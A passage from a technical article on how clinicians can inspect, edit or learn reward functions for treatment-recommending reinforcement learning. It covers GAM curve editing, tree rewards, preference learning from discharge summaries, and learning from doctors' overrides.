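| Tree | Move a threshold | Count mean pressure as low below 70 instead of 65 | The scores of the leaves, though some patients move to a different leaf |
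| Weighted sum or curves | Remove a variable | Set the creatinine curve to zero | The other curves, including any that also reflect kidney function |
| Any, including a neural network | Add a penalty | Subtract 20 points when fluid exceeds a daily limit | The whole learned formula |

The last column holds only if the software doesn't refit the reward after each correction.

A clinician can change a weight by editing one number, but the effect is easy to misjudge because reward points have no natural unit. As Chang and colleagues point out, rescaling a reward, for example by doubling every weight, doesn't change which policy is best, so only the ratios between weights matter. The seven weights in Yu and colleagues' ventilator reward add up to 1. If a clinician raises the weight for going back on the ventilator from 0.02 to 0.12, the other six have to shrink by about a tenth to keep that total.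 Their ratios to each other stay the same, but each now counts for much less relative to the raised weight.

### Editing curves with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and data scientists edit the curves of a GAM by hand. It edits models that predict risks, such as a patient's chance of dying, not treatment rewards. But an additive reward consists of the same kind of curves, so the tools could work on it too.

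The program runs in a web browser and shows one curve at a time, starting with the variable that has the largest average effect on the predictions. Each curve is a series of short flat steps, and each step covers a small range of values. The user draws a box around some of the steps and picks a tool:

- Move drags the selected steps up or down.
- Interpolate replaces them with a straight line from the first step to the last.
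- Align sets them all to the level of the left end, the right end or the average.
- The monotonicity tool makes the stretch rise throughout, or fall throughout.
- Delete sets them to zero.

The monotonicity tool changes the curve as little as it can. For example, four neighbouring steps might have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, with 30 patients in the second step and 10 in the third. The third score breaks the rising order, so the program replaces the second and third scores with their average weighted by patient numbers, 0.45, and leaves the other two unchanged.

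Deleting works because the program first centres every curve so that its average contribution is zero, and a deleted group therefore counts as average. Without centring, a reward curve could run from −3 to −1, and deleting a stretch would set it to zero, making it the highest-reward part of the curve.

During editing, the program keeps recalculating the model's accuracy on a sample of patients. The user can view it for the whole sample, for patients in the selected stretch, or for a subgroup such as women. Another panel shows who the affected patients are. An earlier paper, *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), explains how the program finds variables correlated with the selection. For each variable, the program compares the distribution among the selected patients with the distribution among all patients, then lists the variables with the largest differences first. If women make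 up 50% of all patients and 70% of the selected ones, sex will rank high.

The program also saves each edit with a time, an identifier and a note on the reason, and users can return to any earlier version. They must review and confirm every edit before saving the model.

### What the physicians changed

Two physicians on the research team each used the program on a different model. The sepsis model was trained on the records of 26,564 children and predicted whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis. The physician found a peak in risk at a body temperature of about 35.6 °C and replaced it with a straight line. There is no physiological reason for a child at that temperature to be in more danger than a colder one. The physician also flattened a dip between 39.4 and 40 °C, which may have come from doctors waiting to see whether fever medicine worked and could have made these children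 seem healthier than they were. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said.

For fast breathing, the team used the monotonicity tool rather than a straight line. Risk stayed level over a wide range of moderately raised breathing rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. The monotonicity tool removed the small dips in risk but kept this plateau, which a straight line would have erased.

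The blood pressure edit depended on values as well as physiology. Predicted risk fell again at very low pressures, where there were few patients (19 of 5,000 were more than 20 mmHg below the norm for their age) and many of the readings were probably errors. The physician raised the predicted risk there anyway, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case of sepsis. For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, Wang and colleagues would favor avoiding them.

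The second model predicted deaths from pneumonia and was built from data on 14,199 patients. Its predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to the level of people 30 years younger. The team raised the risk for these patients to match that of slightly younger ones. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and caused two more false alarms. The program showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. The team also removed the effect of asthma. The model had treated asthma as protective, probably because patients with asthma had received earlier and more intensive care.

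An edit like the one for asthma can make a model less accurate on past records, because those patients did die less often under the care they received. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on past data as secondary to how the model performs in use. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there.

### The user study

For their user study, Wang and colleagues recruited seven data scientists, not clinicians, through the online forum of a GAM software library. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media, and all had built GAMs for work. The model predicted whether people would repay a loan, a topic that requires no specialist knowledge. After an eight-minute tutorial, each participant worked through a list of suggested edits while thinking aloud, then completed a survey and an interview. Each session took about an hour.

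On a seven-point scale, the participants rated the program an average of 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. These are good ratings, but they come from people who already used GAMs and followed the library's forum. The study had no comparison group and didn't test whether the edits improved the model.

The participants disagreed about one suggested edit. The model gave people with almost no debt slightly worse odds of repaying than people with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one to make the curve monotone and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. Another wanted to ask finance experts first, and another left the trend unchanged. Doctors looking at an odd reward curve could easily disagree in the same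 way, because the curve doesn't show whether its shape is an error, a fact about patients or a matter of policy.

Some participants were also wary of any editing by hand. One would have preferred to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern. Another warned, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot rule out biased or malicious edits and call for guidelines.

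### Why a reward is harder to edit than a predictor

When the team raised the risk curve for patients over 100, predicted risk rose immediately for those patients and stayed the same for everyone else. Editing a reward, by contrast, has no effect until the agent replans, and replanning can change doses even for patients whose scores the clinician did not edit.

A search of computer-science preprints found no study in which clinicians edited a learned treatment reward, though one may exist in the medical literature. Chang and colleagues recommend that experts audit and modify such rewards, but report no edits by clinicians. The physicians' work with GAM Changer is evidence that doctors can spot odd curves and reshape them, but not that reshaping a reward improves treatment.

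The additive reward for low blood pressure is a good test case because its systolic curve stays high near 200 mmHg. Suppose the curve is flat at +0.4 from 140 mmHg upwards, and a clinician wants to keep that score up to 180 and then lower it. The align tool would do nothing because the stretch is already level, and the monotonicity tool would also leave a flat line unchanged. The clinician has to drag the last step down, say to −0.8 at 220, and interpolate from 180. A pressure of 210 then scores −0.5.

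Now take a patient at 160, well below the edited stretch. Keeping the vasopressor dose would leave the pressure at 160, for a score of +0.4. Raising the dose would earn 0.1 on other curves, with equal chances of a pressure of 170 or 210. Looking only at the next step, the two options compare like this:

| | Keep the dose | Raise the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
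| After the edit | 0.4 | ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−0.5) + 0.1 = 0.05 |

At a pressure of 160, the old policy raises the dose and the new one leaves it unchanged, although the clinician did not change the score there. The best result available from 160 also falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so treatments likely to lead to 160 become slightly less attractive two hours earlier, when the patient is at 130. GAM Changer's display of affected patients would miss both cases because it would select only patients with pressures above 180.

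After this edit, the software has to recompute:

1. the score of every recorded or predicted state with a systolic pressure above 180;
2. the long-term value of every treatment in every state, since any of them might lead to such a pressure;
3. the policy, with the same settings as before, including any constraint that keeps it close to doctors' usual practice;
4. the estimated returns of the old and new policies, both under the edited reward.

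The fourth item is easy to get wrong. The edit only lowers scores, so the best achievable return cannot rise. Comparing the new policy's return under the new reward with the old policy's return under the old reward could therefore make a sensible correction look like a loss.

The model that predicts how patients respond to treatment can stay the same because it doesn't depend on the reward. The software must not simply relearn the reward from the same records, because the flat end would probably come back. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) describes a similar arrangement outside medicine, in which a tutoring system adjusts the weights on its teaching goals and then recomputes its policy by planning, partly because trial and error could harm the learner.

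The clinician would then need to see:

- the old and new curves, with the number of recorded patients at each pressure;
- the total score for typical patients above 180, because the other curves still count;
- the states in which the recommended dose has changed, beginning with those outside the edited stretch;
- how often doctors gave the newly recommended dose in those states;
- the predicted effect on other goals, such as time spent with a mean pressure below 65.

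Running the planning step several times without any edit would also help. If the doses differ as much between those runs as they do before and after the edit, the clinician can't conclude that the edit caused the change.

One round of inspection and editing will rarely be enough. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes human intervention as a way to edit the reward during training. Clinicians can intervene this way only on recommendations for recorded or simulated patients.

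### Tree-structured rewards

A tree offers another form that people can edit. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, built such rewards from people's comparisons of trajectories. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about whether one variable reaches a threshold, and ends in leaves that each hold a single score. A small clinical version could look like this:

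- mean pressure below 65: −1.0
- mean pressure 65 or above, lactate below 2: +1.0
- mean pressure 65 or above, lactate 2 or above: −0.2

Unlike a sum of separate curves, the tree can make lactate matter only when the pressure is adequate. Its scores also jump at the thresholds. A patient with normal lactate gains two points when the pressure goes from 64 to 65 and nothing when it goes from 65 to 75, so the policy may escalate treatment to achieve a difference within measurement error.

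To learn the tree, the program first estimates a total score for each trajectory from the comparisons. It spreads that score evenly over the trajectory's steps and gives each leaf the average of the steps that fall in it. Suppose two ten-step trajectories score 10 and −5, or 1 and −0.5 per step. A leaf with six steps from the first and two from the second gets (6 × 1 − 2 × 0.5)/8, or about 0.63. The program then splits leaves wherever this improves the fit, with each split changing only the leaf being split, and prunes the tree to balance accuracy against size.

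Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks with 600 to 620 comparisons each, or about an hour of human time. When a computer made the comparisons using the true reward, the resulting policies matched policies trained on that reward in two tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. With comparisons from 62 people, the method worked well on two tasks and failed on the other two.

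A reader can find the cause of some failures in the tree itself. In one task, a small car had to drive to a goal that could be anywhere around it. The car always started facing right, so most successful drives in the data went straight ahead. The learned tree therefore penalised leaving a narrow corridor, and the car sometimes drove straight on even when the goal was behind it. Anyone reading the tree could find the questions about the corridor. Bewley and Lecue also produced short text summaries of which leaves a run had passed through. A similar summary could show a doctor which parts of a patient's course earned or lost points.

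Small errors in a leaf also affected behaviour. In a maze task, the leaf with the highest score extended slightly beyond the food the program was supposed to reach, and some runs ended just short of the food. In a moon-landing task, one tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, so the lander crashed. When a person spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalised descending faster than a set limit, and the landings became softer.

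In these cases, spreading the comparisons over more of the training corrected the tree, and Bewley and Lecue report no edits by hand. A hand edit may also be lost during further learning. A later paper on the same kind of reward, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), regrows the tree from scratch at each update because building on the existing tree locked in poor early choices. A clinician's corrected threshold would disappear at the next update unless the software stored it as a fixed rule.

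Moving a threshold can also affect more of the formula than changing a leaf. In Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's range-based reward, which works much like a large tree, shifting the line between low and medium blood pressure changes which patients belong to 162 of its 243 combinations of ranges.

### Correlated variables

The intensivist who reviewed that reward doubted that creatinine belonged in a decision about fluids and vasopressors. A clinician with the same doubt could set the creatinine curve to zero in Chang and colleagues' additive reward, but the separate curves for urea nitrogen and urine output also reflect kidney function. If poor kidney function lowers the reward by 0.6 points through the creatinine curve and 0.5 through the urea curve, deleting the creatinine curve leaves a penalty of 0.5. Removing creatinine from the data and refitting the reward could leave a larger penalty,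 because the new urea curve may include much of what creatinine used to contribute.

In the GAM Changer study, one data scientist raised the score for people with little debt and expected other variables, such as the number of open accounts, to reflect those people's lack of experience with loans. An editor may want this, but it is a problem when a clinician believes an edit has removed an effect that other variables still carry.

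Blood pressure has the same problem, since systolic, diastolic and mean pressure each have a curve. Mean pressure is roughly a third of the systolic value plus two thirds of the diastolic. A patient at 200 over 50 has a mean of about 100, which is inside the favoured range, so the mean-pressure curve does not penalise the high systolic pressure. To discourage high systolic pressure in such patients, a clinician has to make the systolic penalty large enough to outweigh whatever the other two curves add.

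Correcting an obvious mistake can make a reward worse. The linear version of Chang and colleagues' reward scored higher lactate as better, perhaps because this compensated for a poor fit on correlated measurements. If so, a clinician who reversed only the lactate weight would remove the compensation and leave the errors it offset. GAM Changer's list of correlated variables would help the clinician find the related curves, but it doesn't show how to adjust them.

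### Penalties and hard exclusions

Adding a penalty sets a trade-off between the penalized outcome and everything else in the reward, though it can look like the safest edit because it leaves the learned formula intact. In the AI Clinician's reward, survival scored +100 and death −100, so each death in place of a survival lowers the total by 200 points. If a clinician subtracts 20 points for each patient with fluid overload, preventing overload in 100 patients raises the total by 2,000 points. Ignoring discounting, a policy that maximizes this reward would allow up to ten additional deaths to prevent those 100 cases, which few clinicians who chose a 20-point penalty would intend.

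An agent can still favor an action that risks a very large penalty if the penalty is unlikely enough. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (2025) presents a reward for a robot that encourages people with dementia to talk about their memories. The robot loses 200 points if a session ends early and gains 15 for completing it. Suppose one way of talking would earn the 15 points unless it upset the person enough to end the session, and the alternative would score zero. Ignoring the smaller rewards along the way, the riskier choice has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of an early end is below 15/215, or about 7%.

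A hard exclusion removes a treatment from the program's options. If the rule forbids vasopressor doses above a limit when the mean pressure is over 100, the program cannot choose those doses, however large their expected benefit. The exclusion must apply during planning as well as when the recommendation is displayed. Otherwise the program may withhold treatment now because its plan includes a large dose later, which the rule will then block.

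A rule can forbid a dose, but it cannot forbid a patient's blood pressure from reaching 200, because some patients may get there whatever the doctor does. If the penalty for that outcome is infinite and every available treatment carries some chance of it, all the treatments score minus infinity, and the scores no longer distinguish a small risk from a large one. For outcomes, a clinician therefore has to set a finite penalty or a limit on the acceptable risk. A flat ban on a dose also applies in the unusual case where the patient needs it.

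## The case for flexible black-box reward models

A blood pressure that is alarming in one patient is normal for another, and a dose that would be unsafe on the first day may be right on the third. Doctors make exceptions like these every day, and nobody can list them all in advance. Researchers who prefer black-box rewards argue that any formula short enough to read will omit most of these exceptions, while a neural network can learn them from examples.

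Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, make this argument about dosing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Earlier dosing programs often earned their reward by keeping a single lab value in range, the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), which measures how quickly blood clots. Doctors also consider other illnesses, other drugs, genetic factors and urgency, and dosing guidelines differ between patients with a clot in a vein and patients with coronary artery disease. Lim and Lee add that hospitals use far too many drugs for experts to design a separate reward for each.

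### Combinations and timing

An additive reward scores each variable separately, so it cannot express how variables matter in combination. A doctor might take off one point for low blood pressure, nothing for a fast heart rate on its own, and three points for the two together, because together they suggest shock. An additive reward with the same individual scores can only give the pair −1 + 0 = −1. A designer could add a term for this pair, but would first have to know that it matters. Sepsis programs often track 48 variables, which form 1,128 pairs and 17,296 groups of three. A neural network combines all its inputs, so a designer doesn't have to choose which pairs or groups to include.

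Some combinations don't need a flexible reward, though. A vasopressor helps a patient in severe shock and may harm one with mild sepsis, but an additive reward on the patient's next state can handle this because the program predicts different effects for the two patients. A combination in doctors' treatment choices is therefore a reason to use a flexible reward only when it comes from what they want for the patient.

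Goals can also differ between patients and change during an illness. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, drops the usual assumption that a single fixed reward explains all the recorded decisions. One of Islam's methods groups records that seem to reflect the same reward. Another, THEMES, divides each trajectory into phases and learns a policy for each one. On three clinical datasets, THEMES outperformed every method Islam compared it with. This is evidence that timing matters, but it's weaker evidence for black-box rewards, since a clinician could read three short formulas, one for each phase.

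### The Bradley-Terry model

Many of the things doctors care about never appear as a number in the chart, but doctors can still recognise a better course when they compare two patients. Preference-based reward learning needs a rule that connects such comparisons to rewards, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the returns of trajectories A and B under the current reward function. If the returns are 2 and 1, the probability that a clinician prefers A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. This probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal returns give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

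Training starts with a network that gives more or less arbitrary rewards. For each comparison, the computer calculates a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clinician's choice. If the model put 73% on A, the loss is 0.31 if the clinician chose A and 1.31 if the clinician chose B. The computer then adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, which mostly means raising the returns of preferred trajectories and lowering those of the others.

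A comparison covers the whole trajectory, so it doesn't show which hours made the difference. If trajectory A includes a day of low blood pressure and an early removal of the breathing tube, the clinician's preference for A counts in favour of both. To tell their effects apart, the network needs other comparisons in which only one of them happened, and if the two always occur together, more comparisons won't help.

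The model also works with readable rewards. Bewley and Lecue fitted their trees to comparisons, so using doctors' comparisons is not in itself a reason to use a neural network.

### Turning discharge summaries into comparisons

Collecting thousands of comparisons from doctors is expensive, and researchers must also decide whose judgement to use. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study, allows for separate labels from patients and care providers, who may disagree. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) instead used existing discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay to describe the patient's illness, response to treatment and condition on leaving.

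Their method, CN-PR (short for clinical narrative-informed preference rewards), keeps the parts of the summary that contain clinical interpretation and drops laboratory tables and imaging reports. It adds a few facts, such as whether the patient was on dialysis at the start and end of intensive care. A large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then reads the text and scores the patient's course from 1 to 5:

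- 1: the patient died abruptly, and better care might have changed the outcome
- 2: the patient died after a long or largely irreversible decline
- 3: the patient survived with a very poor outcome, such as new dependence on dialysis or discharge to a hospice
- 4: the patient partly recovered, with significant remaining problems
- 5: the patient recovered well

The language model also gives each summary a relevance score between 0 and 1. The score is high for a summary that describes blood pressure, fluids and vasopressors in detail, and low for one about a patient whose stay had little to do with sepsis. In an example from the paper, a patient briefly needed a vasopressor, received two coronary stents and went home with chronic heart failure. The model rated this patient's course 4, with a relevance of 0.82.

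The scale includes value judgements that a doctor could dispute. It ranks a long death from untreatable illness above a sudden one, which makes sense as a way to discourage preventable deaths, but a family might disagree with that ranking. Although the final reward is unreadable, the instructions to the language model state these judgements in plain English.

Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. The language model's score exactly matched a clinician's 72.2% of the time, and two clinicians' scores matched 73.6% of the time. Nearly all disagreements were by one point. Exact agreement on relevance was lower, at 48.7% between model and clinician and 51.8% between clinicians. The model therefore agreed with these clinicians about as often as they agreed with each other. The clinicians were members of the research team and used the same scale as the model, so the check covers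 how well the model applied the scale, not whether other doctors would have chosen that scale.

### How CN-PR weights the comparisons

Any two patients with different scores can form a comparison, with the higher-scoring trajectory as the preferred one. Tan and colleagues gave some comparisons more influence than others and used a modified Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = w × ln(1 + e^(m − (R_A − R_B)))

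The weight w is the gap between the two scores multiplied by both relevance scores. Comparing a 5 with a 2, with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.8, gives a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. Comparing a 5 with a 4, with both relevance scores at 0.5, gives only 0.25. The weighting reduces the influence of one-point differences, on which clinicians often disagree.

The margin m, which grows with the gap between the scores, pushes the returns further apart. Without a margin or weight, returns of 2 and 1 produce a loss of 0.31. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.69, so training continues to push them apart even though their order is already right. A separate penalty keeps individual rewards from becoming very large.

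### The reward network and its inputs

The network scores one four-hour interval at a time. Its inputs are 48 charted variables and the fluid and vasopressor doses, with each dose on a five-level scale. It converts each dose level into eight learned numbers, then passes these numbers and the charted variables through layers of 128 units to produce a single reward.

The discharge summary supplies the training labels, but the network has to predict them from the chart without seeing the summary. If doctors often write that patients were confused and frightened, the network can learn to penalise this only to the extent that some charted variable reflects it. This limits the argument that black-box rewards can capture what is in the notes, because they can capture only the part that is also reflected in the measurements.

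The charted trajectory and the summary also cover different periods. The trajectory covers at most 72 hours, from a day before the sepsis diagnosis to two days after it, while the summary covers the whole hospital stay. A patient who recovered well from sepsis but had a stroke ten days later may get a low score, which then counts against the earlier treatment.

After training, Tan and colleagues clipped extreme rewards and used the hyperbolic tangent to compress the rest into the range from −1 to 1. They note that this preserves the order of the rewards. That is true for single intervals, but compression can change the order of totals. Suppose trajectory A has rewards of 3 and 0, and trajectory B has rewards of 1 and 1. A has the higher return, 3 against 2. With a scaling constant of 1, compression changes these returns to about 1.00 and 1.52, so B's is now higher. A policy trained on the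 compressed rewards may therefore go against some preferences that the network learned. Tan and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

### Results in Boston and Amsterdam

The main dataset contained 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and 3,877 of these patients died. In the test records, patients with higher summary scores tended to have higher learned rewards (rank correlation 0.63). When the team shuffled the scores among patients and retrained, the new reward was almost unrelated to any outcome.

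The team then trained policies on CN-PR and on three handwritten rewards, using the same algorithm and settings each time. One handwritten reward counted only survival. Another combined survival with organ-failure scores and lactate, and the third combined survival with NEWS2, an early-warning score calculated mainly from vital signs. Another comparison policy chose doses at random.

Each policy had a different reward, so comparing their estimated returns would have made no sense. Instead, the team measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the doses a policy recommended. They then estimated how outcomes changed with this distance, adjusting for age, organ failure, lactate, ventilation, other illnesses and the ratio of heart rate to blood pressure. If patients did worse the further their care was from a policy, this counted in the policy's favour. The table shows the change for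 each standard deviation of distance:

| Outcome | CN-PR | Organ failure and lactate | Survival only | NEWS2 | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston: odds of death in hospital | × 1.62 | × 1.65 | × 1.65 | × 1.36 | × 0.99 |
| Boston: days without organ support, first week | −0.84 | −0.64 | −0.62 | −0.49 | +0.21 |
| Boston: hours until shock resolved | +7.79 | +5.35 | +5.12 | +6.46 | −4.17 |
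| Amsterdam: odds of death in hospital | × 1.72 | × 1.82 | × 1.79 | × 1.36 | × 1.27 |
| Amsterdam: days without organ support, first week | −0.59 | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.34 | +0.04 |
| Amsterdam: hours until shock resolved | +5.64 | +4.22 | +4.44 | +2.45 | −3.27 |

CN-PR was about level with the two best handwritten rewards on deaths, and it had the strongest associations with organ support and shock in both cities. It also did best on discharge destination, scored from 0 for death or hospice to 7 for home. In Boston, each standard deviation of distance from the CN-PR policy was associated with a score 0.47 points lower, compared with 0.38 for the next best policy.

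The Amsterdam test used 4,404 patients from a Dutch database that lacked some of the variables, so the team trained a smaller version of the reward on the Boston records and applied it unchanged to the Dutch patients. They retrained the policies on Dutch data, so the test shows whether the reward carries over to another hospital, not whether the policy does. CN-PR kept its lead on organ support and shock, but its confidence intervals overlap with those of the survival-only reward.

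The result for random doses is a reason for caution about the whole table. In Boston, shock resolved about four hours sooner for each standard deviation that care was *further* from random doses, a difference far too large to be chance. A likely reason is that random doses average out near the middle of the scale, so patients who received no treatment, and were probably less ill, are among the furthest from them. Distance from a policy can therefore reflect how much treatment a patient needed.

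This matters most for the two outcomes on which CN-PR did best. A day on a vasopressor cannot count as a day without organ support, and the team counted any interval with a vasopressor as shock. Because the CN-PR policy uses vasopressors sparingly, patients who received more of them than it recommended will look worse on both measures partly by definition. The discharge result does not have this problem, though the language model also used discharge destination when scoring patients' summaries. Tan and colleagues describe all the results as associations, not as effects of following the policy.

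The team also plotted how the reward changed with dose. For patients with little organ failure, the reward penalised high doses of both treatments, while for the sickest patients it favoured moderate doses over minimal ones. An additive reward with separate curves for dose and severity could not make the effect of dose depend on severity. However, the network may penalise high doses in milder cases because the patients who received them were sicker than their organ-failure scores indicated.

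The study supports using discharge summaries more strongly than it supports using a neural network. It tested CN-PR only against handwritten rewards, not against a readable reward fitted to the same comparisons. A set of curves trained on the same summaries might have done as well, or much worse.

### OMG-RL and sepsis rewards before CN-PR

Lim and Lee's heparin program learned its reward function from doctors' doses instead of comparisons. They used hourly records from 1,911 patients in MIMIC-III, describing each patient with 16 variables and dividing doses into six levels. A group of neural networks learned to predict how patients would respond. The program used these predictions to simulate treatment under its current policy, then adjusted a reward network to score the doctors' trajectories above the simulated ones.

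To check the result, Lim and Lee used a handwritten reward that is close to 1 when the aPTT is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 outside that range. This score rose during training even though the policy was trained on the learned reward. In 36-hour simulated treatments, the policy kept the aPTT score high for at least two hours in about 60% of cases. A policy trained directly on the aPTT reward did about equally well. The study reports a lower success rate for doctors, but that figure comes from real patients' records and the policies' figures come from simulations, so the comparison is weak evidence.

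The learned reward therefore recovered roughly what a one-line formula already expressed. The study does not show that it also learned the other considerations that motivated using a learned reward, and the network lacked the inputs to learn some of them directly. The 16 variables include blood counts, kidney function and blood pressure, but not the patient's other drugs or the reason for giving heparin. Flexibility in combining inputs does not make up for missing ones, so the network could tell a patient with a clot in a vein from one with coronary artery disease only through indirect signs in the other measurements.

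Yu and Huang's sepsis work uses a readable reward, although they call their method deep inverse reinforcement learning. "Deep" refers to the neural network that chooses treatments. The reward is a weighted sum of changes in a few indicators, such as organ-failure scores, mean arterial pressure and lactate. The decision tree added blood oxygen pressure and prothrombin time, a measure of clotting. A doctor could read this reward and change its weights, so any success it had is, if anything, evidence for readable rewards.

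### VentPilot

Lee and colleagues published VentPilot, a program that recommends ventilator settings, in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. It learns from patients' records and incorporates the preferences of intensive care doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods. The study used records from 3,002 adults to develop the program, 283 at Seoul National University Hospital to validate it internally and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic to validate it externally.

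Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator in the Seoul group and 3.1 more in the Mayo group, after weighting to make the patients more comparable. But nobody had assigned patients to follow the recommendations, so, as Nonalgorithmic points out, doctors may have agreed with the program more often when a patient was easier to manage. VentPilot also scored higher than the doctors in off-policy evaluation, but that evaluation used the study's own reward.

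The commentary does not describe the form of VentPilot's reward or how the doctors' preferences enter it. The reward may be a neural network or a short formula with weights that doctors helped choose, so VentPilot's results are not evidence for black-box rewards in particular. They do suggest that researchers can build doctors' preferences into a treatment program and find a favourable association at a second hospital.

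### Learning from overrides

If a black-box reward model has a fault, experts can supply more examples. They might review pairs of trajectories that the network ranks in the wrong order, label them correctly and retrain the network. Once a program is in use, doctors also produce examples whenever they reject its advice. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating each override as a comparison. If the program recommends treatment *r* and the doctor gives *a′* instead, this suggests that *a′* was better for that patient. There would be plenty of data, since doctors override between 46% and 96% of drug alerts, depending on the study.

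Not every override means that the recommendation was wrong. Singh and colleagues describe a program that recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts, but she accepts 95% of all recommendations. A simple count gives two responses for the drug and one against, though only the first clinician made an informed judgement about whether to prescribe it.

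The proposal therefore adds the clinician's skill in the relevant area, κ, to the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

P(a′ preferred to r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(a′) − R(r)))), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

Suppose β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 2, and *a′* is better by one point. A clinician with a skill of 0.9 would choose it 91% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.1 would choose it 67% of the time. An override by the skilled clinician is therefore stronger evidence about the reward.

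Singh and colleagues also distinguish five reasons for an override, and only one of them should change the reward:

| Reason for the override | What the software should update |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something that is missing from the record | The information it has about patients |
| The clinician has the same information and disagrees | The reward |
| There is no time or staff to act on the advice now | Nothing |
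| A hospital rule takes precedence | Its information about local rules |
| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

Without such distinctions, a model could stop making a correct recommendation because doctors find it difficult to follow. If 35 of 50 doctors reject the heart failure drug because they have never started a patient on it, a simple preference model would score the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*.

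Clinicians do not record these reasons, so the software has to infer them from patterns in the overrides. But if it underestimates a clinician's skill, it may treat a sound objection as a lack of confidence and keep making the same recommendation. The proposed reward also depends on how the clinic is paid, because a referral that earns money under one contract costs money under another. A doctor may reasonably want to know whether a recommendation reflects the patient's needs or the contract, and a neural network would not show this.

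The framework came out of work on chronic disease at the company Altitude, where clinicians see the same patients for months and the software can record what happens after each override. Intensive care offers much less of this follow-up. Singh and colleagues have not yet reported tests of the framework's predictions.

### What steering by examples gives up

New comparisons specify what the network should output for certain patients, but they don't determine how it computes that output. Suppose a network contains a unit that responds to both high blood pressure and high vasopressor doses, and adds half a point to the score for either. Doctors notice that patients with dangerously high pressure score too well, so they supply comparisons that favour lower pressure. Training may reverse the unit's effect so that it subtracts half a point, which also lowers the score of every patient with normal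 pressure who needs a high dose. Training might equally well weaken the unit's response to pressure and leave those patients' scores unchanged. The result depends on the other examples and the details of training, and nobody can predict it.

If the original training used 100,000 comparisons, 50 new ones make up about 0.05% of the total and may have no visible effect. The team can give them extra weight, but too much could distort the rewards for patients who resemble those in the new comparisons.

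CN-PR also lets users change the reward by editing the instructions to the language model. A doctor who thinks that a long death is no better than a sudden one could merge the two lowest scores. The team would then have to score all the summaries again, build new comparisons and retrain the network. The doctor would know exactly how the instructions had changed, but not how much the reward for a given dose would change.

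Supporters of black-box rewards can fairly reply that editing a curve can also change doses in unexpected places, but the clinician at least knows that the rest of the reward is the same. With a retrained network, a change in doses may come from the intended correction, a side effect elsewhere in the reward, or chance differences between training runs. The team can look for side effects by comparing the old and new rewards on thousands of recorded patients. If it finds one, it can add a separate penalty or retrain the network on more comparisons.

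## The case for placing clinical control outside a learned reward

Clinicians can control a treatment program without correcting a learned reward or retraining a network. They can write the reward formula themselves, leave the weights on competing outcomes open until a particular patient has to choose, or check the recommended treatments and focus less on the formula behind them.

### A ventilation reward written with clinicians

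IntelliLung, a European project with 15 medical and technical partners, is building software to recommend ventilator settings. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *IntelliLung* how clinicians helped choose the patients, measurements and reward. The main goal is to shorten ventilation, because long periods on a ventilator can injure the lungs, cause infections and weaken the diaphragm. The second is to keep oxygen levels and vital signs in a safe range. Most earlier ventilation programs instead used a reward based on survival.

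For each hour on the ventilator, the reward is

r = range score − 1 + w × (ventilator-free days / 30)

The range score is the weighted share of seven measurements that are inside limits set with experienced physicians:

| Measurement | Safe range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.3 to 7.45 | 2 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | 55 to 80 mmHg | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, from a blood sample | 88 to 96% | 2 |
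| Oxygen saturation, from a skin sensor | 88 to 96% | 2 |
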